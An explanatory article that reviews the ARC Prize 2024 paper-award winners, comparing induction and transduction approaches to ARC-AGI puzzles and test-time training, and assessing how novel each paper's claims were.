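# The ARC Prize 2024 paper award winners and what they claimed was new

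## The prize, the puzzles and three kinds of novelty

ARC Prize is an annual competition for software that solves coloured-grid puzzles called ARC-AGI. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first puzzles in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns a skill it has never practised. In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered more than $1 million to people who could solve the puzzles and would share their code. Most of that money depended on scores. A separate $75,000 was for papers, and three papers won it in December 2024.

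Wen-Ding Li and colleagues won the $50,000 first prize for *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, which compares two ways of solving the puzzles and combines them. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues received $20,000 for *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, which briefly updates a model's weights on each puzzle before the model answers it. Clément Bonnet and Matthew Macfarlane received $5,000 for *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, which uses a vector of numbers in place of a written program. The winners were chosen from 47 submissions, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the following year's contest.

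The organisers meant these awards for new concepts, but it is hard to say what was new in the three papers. Entrants had used computers to search for puzzle-solving programs since at least 2020, and neural networks were already common by 2024. "New" can also mean an idea nobody had thought of, a fact nobody had checked, or a system nobody had built.

### How a puzzle works

The 2019 benchmark is now called ARC-AGI-1, because a successor came out in 2025, but the three papers call it ARC. Each puzzle starts with a few demonstration pairs, usually about three. A pair consists of an input grid and the output grid that the puzzle's hidden rule makes from it. The task is to produce the missing output grid for a new test input. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours, which researchers usually write as the digits 0 to 9. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old rules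 is of limited help. Chollet designed the puzzles to need no outside knowledge beyond basics such as objects, counting and symmetry.

Real puzzles take up a lot of room on a page. Here is an invented one with a single row of three cells:

- [1,0,0] becomes [0,0,1]
- [2,0,3] becomes [3,0,2]
- [7,7,0] becomes [0,7,7]

The test input is [0,4,5]. The rule is "reverse the row", so the answer is [5,4,0].

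Scoring is by exact match. An answer of [5,4,4] scores zero, and so does a 30-by-30 grid with 899 of its 900 cells right. A contestant gets two attempts at each test input, and one correct attempt is enough. The second attempt helps because the demonstration pairs sometimes fit more than one rule. "Swap the two end cells" fits all three pairs above as well as "reverse the row" does. The two rules always agree on a row of three, but if the test input were [0,4,5,6], reversal would give [6,5,4,0] and swapping the ends would give [6,4,5,0]. A contestant who had thought of both rules could submit both grids.

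### Induction and transduction

There are two broad ways to get from the pairs to the answer, and the winning papers lean on the difference throughout.

Induction means finding an explicit rule that explains the demonstration pairs, then running it on the test input. On ARC the rule is usually a short computer program, and writing such programs automatically is called program synthesis. Given demonstration pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), the system looks for a program f such that f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every pair, and outputs f(x) for the test input x.

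For the row puzzle, suppose the system's first candidate is "sort the cells from low to high". That correctly turns [1,0,0] into [0,0,1] and [7,7,0] into [0,7,7]. But on the middle pair it turns [2,0,3] into [0,2,3], where the right output is [3,0,2], so the system rejects it. "Reverse the row" gives the right output for all three pairs, so the system runs it on [0,4,5] and gets [5,4,0].

In transduction, a system predicts the output grid directly from the demonstration pairs and the test input, without producing an explicit rule. The answer is g(x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x), where g is typically a trained neural network. Unlike the program f, which is different for every puzzle, g is ordinarily the same for all of them, although test-time training, the subject of Akyürek and colleagues' paper, adjusts g a little for each puzzle.

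The network may well compute something close to reversal when it produces [5,4,0], but it outputs only a grid, so there is no stated rule to test on the demonstration pairs. Induction includes that check, but the system must be able to express the rule as a program and find that program, and some rules that people grasp at a glance are awkward to code. Bonnet and Macfarlane's latent programs do not fit neatly into either approach.

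### Three sets of puzzles, and scores that do not line up

A percentage on ARC-AGI-1 is hard to interpret without knowing which set of puzzles it refers to. The training set has 400 easier puzzles. The public evaluation set, which some authors call the validation set, has another 400 puzzles and is available for anyone to download. The three papers report most of their results on this set. The semi-private set has 100 unpublished puzzles. The organisers use it to test systems that run over the internet, including commercial models, so its puzzles pass through other companies' servers. They awarded the 2024 prize money for scores based on results on the private set, which has another 100 unpublished puzzles. Entries for it ran on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The day after launch, ARC Prize (2024) gave the limits as one P100 graphics processor for up to 12 hours and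 no internet access, which ruled out calls to models like GPT-4.

People soon mixed these sets up. About a week into the competition, a thread on X reported that a new method by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had scored 51% against a previous record of 34%. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* recounts that the 51% came from part of the public set and the 34% from the private set. Greenblatt's method needed the internet, so it could not run on the private set.

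How far apart can two sets be? On the secondary leaderboard, which allowed internet access and far more computing power, the organisers scored each system on both the semi-private and the public set. When it announced the winners, ARC Prize (2024) listed these results at the top:

| System | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Berman | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| BARC + MIT | 47.5% | 62.8% |
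| Ryan Greenblatt | 43% | 42% |

The order of the top two depends on the set. BARC + MIT leads on the public puzzles by about four points and trails on the semi-private ones by about six. (BARC is Li and colleagues' project. This entry was joint work by researchers at MIT and Cornell, as ARC Prize (2024) explained in a separate post, so the 47.5% does not belong to either of the two top papers alone.)

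Some of the difference between scores on the two sets is chance. If we treat the puzzles as a random sample, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points on 100 puzzles and about 2.5 on 400. The 15-point drop for BARC + MIT is nearly three times the standard error of such a difference, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. The semi-private puzzles could be harder, or the system's builders could have fitted their choices to the public puzzles, which they could see. Greenblatt's system did not drop at all, which is evidence against the semi-private set being harder for every system, but three systems are too few to settle the question. The organisers cited anecdotal evidence that the sets differ in difficulty for people, and called comparisons across sets "tricky". A comparison between two methods is safest when both ran on the same puzzles with similar resources.

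### How the 2024 competition came out

Over the five months of the competition, the best score on the private set rose from 33% (the organisers had put the starting record at 34% in June) to 55.5%. The team with the top score, MindsAI, was ineligible because it did not release its code, so the first prize for scores went to the ARChitects, with 53.5%. The $600,000 grand prize went unclaimed because no team reached the required 85%. The competition drew 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams.

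A good score on this set was weaker evidence of a new idea than it might seem. According to the organisers, teams in the 2020 Kaggle contest had between them solved 49% of the private puzzles, all using some form of brute-force program search, which tries huge numbers of candidate programs with little guidance. With hindsight, pooling their correct answers would have beaten the 40% that took second prize for scores in 2024. The private set had also not changed since 2019, and contestants had made about 10,000 submissions against it, which left plenty of room for methods to fit its quirks.

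Frontier models soon overtook these scores. On 20 December 2024, the month of the awards, Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set within a $10,000 compute limit, and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power (quoted in Willison, 2024). By November 2026 the top ARC-AGI-1 score in ARC Prize's *Results* was 98.5%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and several other models. That figure is not directly comparable with the 55.5%, because these models run without the Kaggle limits and apparently on the semi-private set (the label in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026)).

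### What the organisers were rewarding

The organisers said the paper awards were for novel concepts, regardless of score. The results are reasonably consistent with that. The ARChitects had the best eligible score in the competition, but their paper was a runner-up and won $2,500. Bonnet and Macfarlane's paper won third prize, although their method was not among the listed high scores on either leaderboard.

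The emphasis on concepts came from the competition's purpose. Knoop described it as an experiment to test one question: "are new ideas needed for AGI?" The organisers define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills. The founders thought new ideas were needed. They believed the field had stalled in early 2024 because everyone was scaling up the same kind of large language model, and they took the unclaimed grand prize as strong evidence that the solution did not yet exist.

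They also named three families of approach that had driven the year's progress: using neural networks to write programs or guide the search for them, test-time training, and combining program synthesis with transduction. Akyürek and colleagues' paper uses test-time training, and Li and colleagues' combines program synthesis with transduction, while Bonnet and Macfarlane's does not fit neatly into any of the three. The founders chose papers that impressed them, but they had bet publicly on new ideas turning up, so the case for novelty has to come from the papers.

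A more detailed scoring scheme exists for later years. For the 2025 paper awards, ARC Prize published a rubric with six criteria, each marked from 0 to 5 and all weighted equally:

- accuracy, meaning the score on the leaderboard
- universality, or how well the approach carries over to other problems
- progress, or how much the paper raises anyone's chance of reaching 85%
- theory, meaning how well the paper explains why the method works and not merely how
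- completeness, or how fully it covers the submission
- novelty relative to existing public research

ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* page for the 2026 awards lists the same six criteria. The stated aim is to reward "conceptual progress", and the accompanying code need not score highly.

It is unclear whether the 2024 judges used this rubric. If they did, novelty was one of six criteria, worth at most 5 of 30 points, the same as accuracy. A thorough, well-explained paper with a strong score and modest novelty could then beat a more original one, so the ranking of the three papers is a poor guide to how new each was.

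### Three kinds of claim

Since the awards cannot settle the matter, this section distinguishes three kinds of novelty that a paper can claim. The distinction is a working one and does not come from the organisers.

A conceptual claim is that the authors have a new idea or mechanism that would matter beyond their own system. An empirical claim is that they have learned something about existing methods through a controlled comparison, changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. An engineering claim is that they have made known parts work better by choosing, combining or scaling them.

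A team building a system for row puzzles like the one above might find that adding a third demonstration pair halves the error rate when the network and training data stay the same. That is an empirical result, even if every part of the network is ten years old. If the same team attaches one laboratory's program generator to another laboratory's filter and solves ten more puzzles in a hundred, they have an engineering result. A conceptual claim would need something like a new way of representing "reverse the row" that could in principle work just as well for sentences or molecules.

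The natural place to start is the authors' own list of contributions, since that is what they have agreed to be held to. But authors have every reason to call their work novel, so the next step is to look at what existed before. An earlier paper with the same mechanism refutes a claim of conceptual novelty. It barely weakens an engineering claim, because the authors acknowledge from the start that the parts are old, and it weakens an empirical claim only if the earlier researchers had already run the same comparison.

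Researchers usually use ablation to find out which component produces a gain. They remove one part of the system, run it again and see how far the score falls. If a paper introduces a new mechanism along with a much larger training set, removing the mechanism might lower the score by two points while removing the extra data lowers it by twenty. The mechanism might still be new, but the high score would be weak evidence of its value, and the paper's main achievement may be the data, which is engineering. Ablations have limits too, because parts interact, and a component that looks useless alone can matter a good deal when combined with others.

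One paper can make all three kinds of claim, and some may hold up better than others. The distinction between conceptual and engineering claims is the least clear. Joining two known parts is engineering by the definition above, but the reason for joining them can be an idea in its own right. This problem arises immediately with Li and colleagues' paper, which has "combining" in its title.

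## Li et al.: induction and transduction solve different puzzles

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of a language model to write programs and another to write grids, using the same puzzles for both, and compared what each copy could solve. Two systems that each solve a fifth of the ARC puzzles will rarely solve the same fifth, but this may be because they learned from different examples or because one is the better network. Li, Hu and colleagues tried to remove those explanations by using the same model and training puzzles.

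### One model, trained twice

The model is Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues chose it because its original training included source code. They write each grid as text, with one colour word per cell, so a row might read "Black Gray Black".

Each training puzzle has demonstration pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), a test input x with its correct output y, and a program f that turns every input into its output. Training the transduction copy means lowering this loss, averaged over the training puzzles:

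−log t(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

Here t(y | …) is the probability that the network gives to the correct output grid. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as it falls. The induction copy gets the same inputs, but its target is the text of the program:

−log i(f | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

On a new puzzle, the induction copy writes thousands of candidate programs, and the system keeps only those that reproduce every demonstration pair. For the row puzzle from the previous section, the copy might write three programs: "move each cell two places right, wrapping round", "reverse the row" and "swap the two end cells". The first program correctly turns [1,0,0] into [0,0,1], but it turns [2,0,3] into [0,3,2] instead of [3,0,2], so the system discards it. The other two reproduce every pair, and both give [5,4,0] on the test input.

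The transduction copy outputs the grid to which it gives the highest probability. It always produces an answer, but the induction copy sometimes doesn't, so the ensemble uses induction if at least one program passes the filter and transduction otherwise. If the program that moves the cells had been the only candidate, the system would have submitted the transduction copy's grid.

The rule can fail when a program fits the demonstration pairs by luck, because the system then never tries transduction. Li and colleagues found that about 9% of the programs that passed the filter gave the wrong test output. One of them coloured a shape according to how many purple cells it had, using yellow for up to 10, green for 11 to 20, and so on.

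Despite the paper's title, the combining is the least original part. The authors themselves say the two methods can be "trivially ensembled".

### From 100 programs to 400,000 puzzles

The induction loss requires a correct program for every training puzzle, but ARC supplies only grids. So the team hand-wrote Python programs, which they call seeds, for 100 of the training puzzles and later for 160. Each seed contains a description in plain English, a function that solves the puzzle, and a function that generates random new inputs. In one seed, the input has two maroon patterns separated by a blue bar, and the output marks in teal the cells that are empty in both patterns. The input generator draws two random patterns of equal size and puts a blue bar between them.

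Language models then remix the seeds in three steps:

1. A model reads several seed descriptions and writes new ones in the same spirit.
2. The system looks up the seeds whose descriptions are closest to a new one, and a model uses them as examples to write a solver and an input generator.
3. The computer runs the generator to make inputs and the solver to make the matching outputs.

Automatic checks throw out puzzles whose code crashes, whose rule gives different answers on different runs, whose grids exceed 30 cells a side, or whose outputs all equal their inputs. Another check swaps the colours and rejects any puzzle whose rule depends on arithmetic with the colour numbers.

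The input generator is the cleverest part. A puzzle about repairing a repeating pattern needs input grids that repeat except where they are damaged. A language model is likely to make mistakes if it writes such a grid cell by cell, but it can write code that builds one.

Much of the rest had precedents. Li and co-author Kevin Ellis had already trained language models on machine-made variations of human-written programs, with a model writing the inputs directly. RE-ARC, by the programmer Michael Hodel, had a hand-written generator for each of the 400 training puzzles, as *ARC-GEN* (2025) notes. The remixing differs from RE-ARC in making new rules rather than new examples of known ones. The work is good engineering, and its main new part could be useful wherever inputs have to be intricate and exactly right.

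The scaling study is also engineering. Li and colleagues found that adding hand-written seeds soon stopped helping, but adding remixed puzzles kept raising the score. They conjecture that each seed introduces a few core concepts and that enough seeds cover nearly all the important ones, though they don't say how many that takes. If they are right, someone working on a different kind of puzzle might need only a modest amount of hand-written code to get started, but they tested this only on ARC.

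### Different puzzles, and not by chance

These are the main results, as percentages of puzzles solved within two attempts:

| System | Puzzle set | Induction | Transduction | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled study, GPT-4o mini descriptions | Public evaluation | 11.07 | 13.50 | 19.50 |
| Controlled study, GPT-4 descriptions | Public evaluation | 18.78 | 15.25 | 26.50 |
| Scaled system | Public evaluation | 38.00 | 43.00 | 56.75 |
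| Cut-down system | Public evaluation | 14 | 32.25 | 36.5 |
| Cut-down system | Private | 4 | 18 | 19 |

In the controlled study, each copy failed most of the puzzles that the other solved. As a rough check, the two copies' separate scores with GPT-4 descriptions add up to 34.03%, but their combined score was 26.50%. Puzzles that both solved therefore account for at most about 7.5 points, less than half of either copy's total.

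The paper's best evidence directly rules out chance as the explanation for this difference. Training a network involves random choices, so even two models trained for the same job would differ somewhat. Li and colleagues therefore trained many models of each kind with different random seeds (the numbers that fix those choices, unrelated to the hand-written seeds). Models tended to solve the same puzzles as others of their kind, but there was no such strong correlation between induction and transduction models.

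The induction and transduction models shared an architecture and data, but their training differed. According to the paper's appendix, most of the induction models were trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, whereas the transduction models had all their weights adjusted. The repeat runs cannot rule this out as a cause, because all the induction models in them may have been trained the same way. Still, it is hard to see why LoRA would favour counting over shape recognition.

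Induction and transduction do seem to differ on counting and shape recognition. Li et al. also tested their models on ConceptARC, a separate collection that groups puzzles by a single concept. Programs did best on groups such as counting. Transduction was better at judging whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. It also did well on ConceptARC overall, which Li et al. attribute to the puzzles not requiring solvers to combine concepts, something programs are good at. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results.

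For the scaled system, the team used up to 400,000 puzzles, 20,000 candidate programs per puzzle and test-time training for the transduction copy. The system scored 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2%, while the best people reached about 98%. The comparison between induction and transduction is no longer controlled, because only the transduction copy received test-time training and an extra 100,000 RE-ARC examples. The overlap may also have grown. By the same arithmetic as before, the shared puzzles could now amount to 24 points, more than half of either copy's total. Akyürek and colleagues later found that better test-time training let transduction solve 73.5% of the puzzles that induction solves, up from 42.2%.

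The full system needed too much computing power for the Kaggle contest. The cut-down version had no test-time training and wrote only a few hundred programs per puzzle (336 in the text, 384 in the table of results). These cuts hurt induction most, and adding it to transduction raised the private-set score by only one percentage point, from 18% to 19%. So the finding helped very little in the contest, at least with this much computing power.

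### How new was the finding?

Li and colleagues' first listed contribution is that the two methods complement each other. They say this contradicts earlier work, above all *RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017), which dealt with spreadsheet text tasks like turning "January" into "jan" from a few examples. *RobustFill* compared a network that writes programs with a nearly identical network that writes the answer directly, both trained on the same synthetic data. (Confusingly, *RobustFill* calls direct prediction "induction".) The program writer got every test output right on 81% of tasks, against 53% for the direct predictor.

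So the controlled design was seven years old, but Li et al. is better described as asking a further question, on harder material, than as contradicting Devlin and colleagues. Devlin and colleagues asked which method scores higher and did not report how far the solved tasks overlapped, so the 81% method and the 53% method may still complement each other. Their result also depended on trying 100 candidate programs per task. With only one candidate, the program writer did about as well as the direct predictor, and giving credit for each correct output separately cut the 28-point gap to about 10.

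According to *ARC Prize 2024*, the organisers' technical report (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), ARC researchers noticed in late 2023, when transduction first scored above zero, that transduction and program search solved "significantly distinct sets of tasks". Li and colleagues later investigated this in detail.

Li et al. have a reasonable answer to this. Any two systems will differ somewhat, and differences in data or design can normally explain why. Their contribution was to hold both fixed and find that the difference remained. Devlin and colleagues had used such controls but had not examined how far the solved problems overlapped, which the ARC community had done only without controls. By the test described in the previous section, this is a sound empirical claim, though not a new idea about how to solve the puzzles.

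Li and colleagues also call the result theoretically unexpected. One can see why by imagining that both copies had learned perfectly from unlimited data. The probability that the transduction copy gives to a grid would then equal the total probability that the induction copy gives to all the programs producing that grid:

t(y | …) = sum of i(f | …) over every program f with f(x) = y

With unlimited data, if the induction copy gave 60% to "reverse the row", 30% to "swap the two end cells" and the rest to programs with other outputs, the transduction copy would give 90% to [5,4,0], the output those two programs share. The two copies would agree on every puzzle. But neither copy had unlimited data, and the theory doesn't specify how fast they should converge, so the gap between them is interesting but doesn't contradict the theory.

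The split may also depend on the domain. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt (2025), in *Beyond Either-Or Reasoning*, compared a pure program writer with a hybrid in which direct predictions set a target for each step of the program. On one set of list-processing tasks, the hybrid solved about 1,150 that the program writer missed, and the program writer solved about 340 that the hybrid missed. On RobustFill's text tasks, the corresponding figures were about 4,900 and 1. This evidence is indirect because the hybrid isn't pure transduction, but it suggests that the two-way split is partly specific to ARC.

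Later papers have tried to explain the split. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) calls it a "central mystery" and sorts puzzles by which method suits them. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that a computer executes a program exactly, so its steps can be chained without introducing errors, while errors build up when a network chains approximate steps. A network that gets each step right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets five steps in a row right only 59% of the time.

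### Does training on 400,000 puzzles defeat the purpose?

The benchmark is supposed to consist of puzzles that nobody can prepare for, and training on 400,000 practice puzzles looks like preparation. Li and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that the true training data is the 160 seeds, and that the remixes are closer to dreams, in which the system uses computing power to turn a small amount of knowledge into a usable form. By their account, the system needs few examples to learn but a lot of computation.

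This is partly right. The seeds solve training puzzles, so they did not leak the evaluation puzzles, and writing 160 short programs takes a modest amount of human work.

But the systems also drew on knowledge from outside the 160 seeds. In the controlled study, induction rose from 11.07% to 18.78% when GPT-4 replaced GPT-4o mini as the writer of puzzle descriptions, with the number of remixed puzzles held at 100,000. The hand-written seeds had not improved, so the gain must have come from GPT-4. The scaled system, which scored 56.75%, also used RE-ARC, with its hand-written programs for all 400 training puzzles, so "160" is an undercount for that system. The team's Python library includes ready-made tools for finding objects and detecting symmetry, which are among the things a puzzle-solver is supposed to work out.

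The organisers later warned of a similar problem on a larger scale, which they called "overfitting on knowledge" (ARC Prize, 2025). A model can absorb so much public material resembling the hidden puzzles that keeping the test set private no longer protects the benchmark. They were concerned about commercial reasoning models, one of which used the correct ARC colour names without having been told them. The remix method deliberately trains a system on material resembling the hidden puzzles, which the organisers suspected had happened with those models, perhaps by accident. The contest's rules allow this, but it makes the scores weaker evidence that the system can learn something unfamiliar.

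Li et al. also concede that their system does not get better at learning by solving new puzzles. They would have preferred one that discovers for itself the knowledge they wrote into the seeds.

### What became of program search

The paper's advice about what to try next is mixed. After reporting how badly induction did with a few hundred samples, Li and colleagues see "a strong payoff for smarter neural program search". A few pages later, they write that engineering a cleverer program search is "unlikely to be fruitful" and call for representations that mix the symbolic and the neural. The two passages are compatible if the first is about efficiency and the second is about covering every kind of puzzle, but Li and colleagues don't say this.

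Later work mostly supports the optimistic passage. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025), which took second place in the 2025 paper awards, describes SOAR, a system that comes close to the self-taught one Li and colleagues had wished for. SOAR writes 3,000 programs per puzzle, makes 3,000 more attempts to repair the promising ones, and then trains the model on the results. It also learns from programs that fail. "Move each cell two places right" is wrong for the row puzzle but correct for a different puzzle in which [2,0,3] becomes [0,3,2], so SOAR replaces the original outputs with the ones the program produced and trains on that new puzzle.

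SOAR solved 52% of the public evaluation set with programs alone and no hand-written solutions, compared with 38% for BARC's induction. The gap overstates the advance because the 52% combines results from five models, some far larger than BARC's. SOAR's 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.25%, about the same as BARC's 8-billion-parameter one, though with 6,000 attempts per puzzle instead of 20,000. When Pourcel and colleagues kept the small model's weights fixed, its score leveled off after about 5,200 attempts. The score rose further only when they trained the model on the search results.

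Program search scored higher with stronger language models. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists ARC-AGI-1 scores including 77.1% for a method that builds up a library of reusable Python functions and 79.6% for one that evolves instructions in plain English. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the search and how much from the newer models. The English instructions are also arguably a step towards the mixed representations that Li and colleagues wanted.

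Other researchers have tried to make the two methods work together. Zenkner and colleagues point out that BARC's halves never interact, since the second runs only if the first fails. In their system, direct prediction guides the first few steps of a program, and the program writer is then free to finish it. On the list-processing tasks mentioned earlier, this solved about 220 that neither comparison system could. *Tycho* (2026) applies the idea to ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark of interactive games. Its agent can write a program that models the game, but may act directly when that is enough.

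Li and colleagues report that their dataset helped the ARChitects, who won the 2024 first prize for scores, and that their models helped Akyürek's team reach a joint 61.9%. Later work suggests that adding more synthetic puzzles no longer improves results. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) worked on ARC-AGI-2 with a grid-predicting model that had already trained on millions of synthetic examples. Further training on 1,920 real puzzles raised its average score from 28.96% to 31.72%, and no version trained on their new synthetic puzzles did better. They generated those puzzles by automatically searching a small programming language, without a language model, so this doesn't directly test remixing.

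The pairing of grids and programs has lasted better. Nguyen and Trinh have a larger reasoning model answer with a grid first and then write a Python program. If the program reproduces the demonstration pairs, its output can serve as the second attempt. This reverses BARC's order, so a wrong program that happens to fit the demonstrations no longer replaces the direct answer.

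## Akyürek et al.: training on the puzzle before answering it

Test-time training was one of the additions Li and colleagues made when they scaled up their system. On its own, it raised their transduction model's score on the public evaluation set from 29.1% to 39.3%. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) focused on test-time training in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (the later title of their prize-winning paper) and got considerably larger gains from it.

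A language model ordinarily solves a puzzle by in-context learning. It reads the demonstration pairs in its prompt and writes an answer without changing its weights, whereas TTT adjusts the weights for each puzzle. But a puzzle has only about three pairs, and a network with billions of weights can memorise them without learning the rule. Much of the method is therefore designed to get more training data from those few pairs.

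### How the method works

The preparation is ordinary fine-tuning on similar puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for the final results and a 1-billion-parameter one for most of the experiments. The training data included new examples that RE-ARC generated for the 400 training puzzles, and new puzzles from 6,426 generator programs written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new puzzles may not have helped, because a model fine-tuned without them did better after test-time training.

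When a new puzzle arrives, the system makes a small training set by hiding one demonstration pair at a time. Given pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), it builds a miniature puzzle for each pair (xⱼ, yⱼ). The other pairs are the demonstrations, xⱼ is the test input and yⱼ is the correct answer. The row-reversal puzzle yields three of these leave-one-out tasks:

| Demonstrations | Test input | Correct output |
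|---|---|---|
| [2,0,3] → [3,0,2] and [7,7,0] → [0,7,7] | [1,0,0] | [0,0,1] |
| [1,0,0] → [0,0,1] and [7,7,0] → [0,7,7] | [2,0,3] | [3,0,2] |
| [1,0,0] → [0,0,1] and [2,0,3] → [3,0,2] | [7,7,0] | [0,7,7] |

The task that hides [2,0,3] is especially useful because training on it pushes the model away from sorting. Sorting the cells from low to high fits both of the task's demonstrations but gives [0,2,3] for the test input instead of [2,0,3]. A program search would reject sorting outright when it checked the demonstration pairs. Transduction has no such check, but leave-one-out training provides a much looser version.

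Three tasks are still too few, so the system makes more by flipping or rotating all the grids of a task together, swapping colours, and shuffling the order of the demonstrations. Swapping 2s and 5s, for instance, changes [2,0,3] → [3,0,2] to [5,0,3] → [3,0,5], and the rule is still reversal. Some transformations change the rule. After a quarter turn clockwise, "move everything down" becomes "move everything left". The task still works for training because all its pairs follow the new rule. The training set can grow to 250 examples per puzzle.

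The model then trains on this set twice. Updating every weight for every puzzle would take a lot of computation, so the system uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Suppose W is a matrix of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA replaces it with W + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor, B is 4,096 by 128, and A is 128 by 4,096. Training changes only A and B, which together hold about 1 million numbers, compared with about 17 million in W. The corrections for one puzzle make up its adapter.

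To answer, the adapted model solves several flipped and rotated versions of the puzzle, each with two orderings of the demonstrations, and the system undoes the transformation on each output. If it flips the row puzzle left to right, the test input [0,4,5] becomes [5,4,0]. The model should then answer [0,4,5], which flips back to [5,4,0]. Akyürek et al. chose this over random sampling because sampling gives no way to make the output grids differ while keeping each one coherent.

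The system then votes in two stages. It keeps the three most common outputs from each transformation, then submits the two most common of those as its two attempts. In the paper's tests, this beat a single vote over all the outputs and came close to the score from always picking the correct grid when any version produced it. After each puzzle, the system discards the adapter and starts the next one from the same fine-tuned model.

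All this took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on an A100 graphics processor. Kaggle entrants had the same amount of time but a much slower chip.

### Which parts do the work

The paper's ablations use the 1-billion-parameter model and 80 puzzles from the public evaluation set, 20 at each of four difficulty levels:

| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model without TTT | 5 |
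| Full method | 29 |
| Training only on the final answer of each task | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Training on single pairs instead of leave-one-out tasks | 18 |
| No transformations in the training set | 13 |

(The 2025 version of the paper prints 5 and 29 as percentages, but they must be counts. 29% of 80 is 23.2 puzzles, and the paper describes a drop of 11 puzzles as 38%, which is right only if the full method solved 29.)

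The jump from 5 to 29 is far too large to be chance, but the loss of 3 puzzles in the version trained only on final answers could easily be. Akyürek and colleagues chose their learning rate and number of passes on these same 80 puzzles, and acknowledge that this may have introduced some bias. Any bias probably favours the full method, since that was the version they were tuning.

Removing the transformations caused the largest loss, 16 puzzles, but this result is hard to interpret. If the system can only reorder the demonstrations, a puzzle with three pairs gives just six leave-one-out tasks, compared with up to 250 with transformations. Unless the authors compensated with more passes, the model in this ablation had much less training as well as less variety.

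On all 400 public puzzles, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. The text of the November 2024 version gives the rise as 39.3% to 47.1%, which contradicts its own table. This looks like a slip, because 39.3% is the score the authors list for BARC's neural model.

The rise to 47.1% also includes the effects of the transformed predictions and the voting, not just TTT. Li and colleagues tested similar parts separately on their own transduction model. Reranking, which scores candidate answers under several transformations of the puzzle, raised its score from 29.1% to 35.3% without TTT. TTT without reranking gave 39.3%, and the two together gave 43.0%. TTT contributed more than reranking in that system, but not by a wide margin.

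When Akyürek and colleagues applied their whole method to BARC's neural model, it scored 53.0%, which they describe as a 35% improvement over BARC's own TTT. That figure uses BARC's 39.3% score without reranking as the baseline. Compared with the 43.0% score with reranking, the improvement is 10 points, or about 23%, which is still a substantial gain from better engineering on the same underlying model.

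Chollet and colleagues made a stronger claim for TTT, writing that no transduction system with fixed weights scored above 11%. That claim is too strong, because BARC's cut-down transduction model scored 18% on the private set without TTT.

### From abstract reasoning to few-shot learning

The November 2024 version claimed to contribute an analysis of TTT's key components, a new way of generating the training data, and a new voting step. It also argued that symbolic parts, such as written programs, may not be strictly necessary for puzzles like these. The 2025 version replaced "Abstract Reasoning" in the title with "Few-Shot Learning" (learning a task from a handful of examples), dropped most of the argument about symbols, and added a second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

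BIG-Bench Hard consists of 27 mostly verbal tasks, such as closing brackets in the right order or putting adjectives in their natural order. Akyürek et al. gave Llama 3.1 8B ten solved examples of each task. In-context learning alone scored 50.5%, and test-time training raised this to 57.8%.

This experiment is less newsworthy than the ARC scores but provides better evidence. Sentences can't be rotated, so Akyürek et al. used no transformations or voting, and they did no fine-tuning beforehand. The gain must therefore come from the weight updates. They averaged the results over five random choices of the ten examples, with standard errors of about 0.4 points. Training on single examples reached only 51.5%, so nearly all of the benefit depended on the leave-one-out format.

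Twelve tasks improved by at least 2 points and two got worse by at least 2, including the evaluation of logical expressions, which fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The authors suggest that TTT helps more with hidden regularities than with step-by-step calculation, but they call the reason an open question. Sharing one adapter across all the tasks helped here, although it had hurt results on ARC. They think this is because ARC puzzles all look alike to the model, so the updates for different puzzles conflict, while the verbal tasks are easy to tell apart and training on some of them helps with others.

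### Who had done this before

Akyürek and colleagues trace TTT to earlier work and do not present it as new. Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik described local learning in 1992, in which a system waits until it sees a test input and then trains on the stored examples most similar to it. In 2020, Yu Sun and colleagues used TTT to help image classifiers handle unfamiliar kinds of images. Test images have no labels, so their system trained on a substitute task that needed none, such as working out how far it had rotated the image. An ARC puzzle is more convenient because it includes solved examples of the task itself.

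Others had already used TTT on ARC. Chollet and colleagues credit Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, of the MindsAI team, with pioneering this in 2023. Their team held the 33% record when the 2024 contest opened. The November 2024 version of the prize paper cites the team's use of TTT, but the 2025 version's reference list does not include them.

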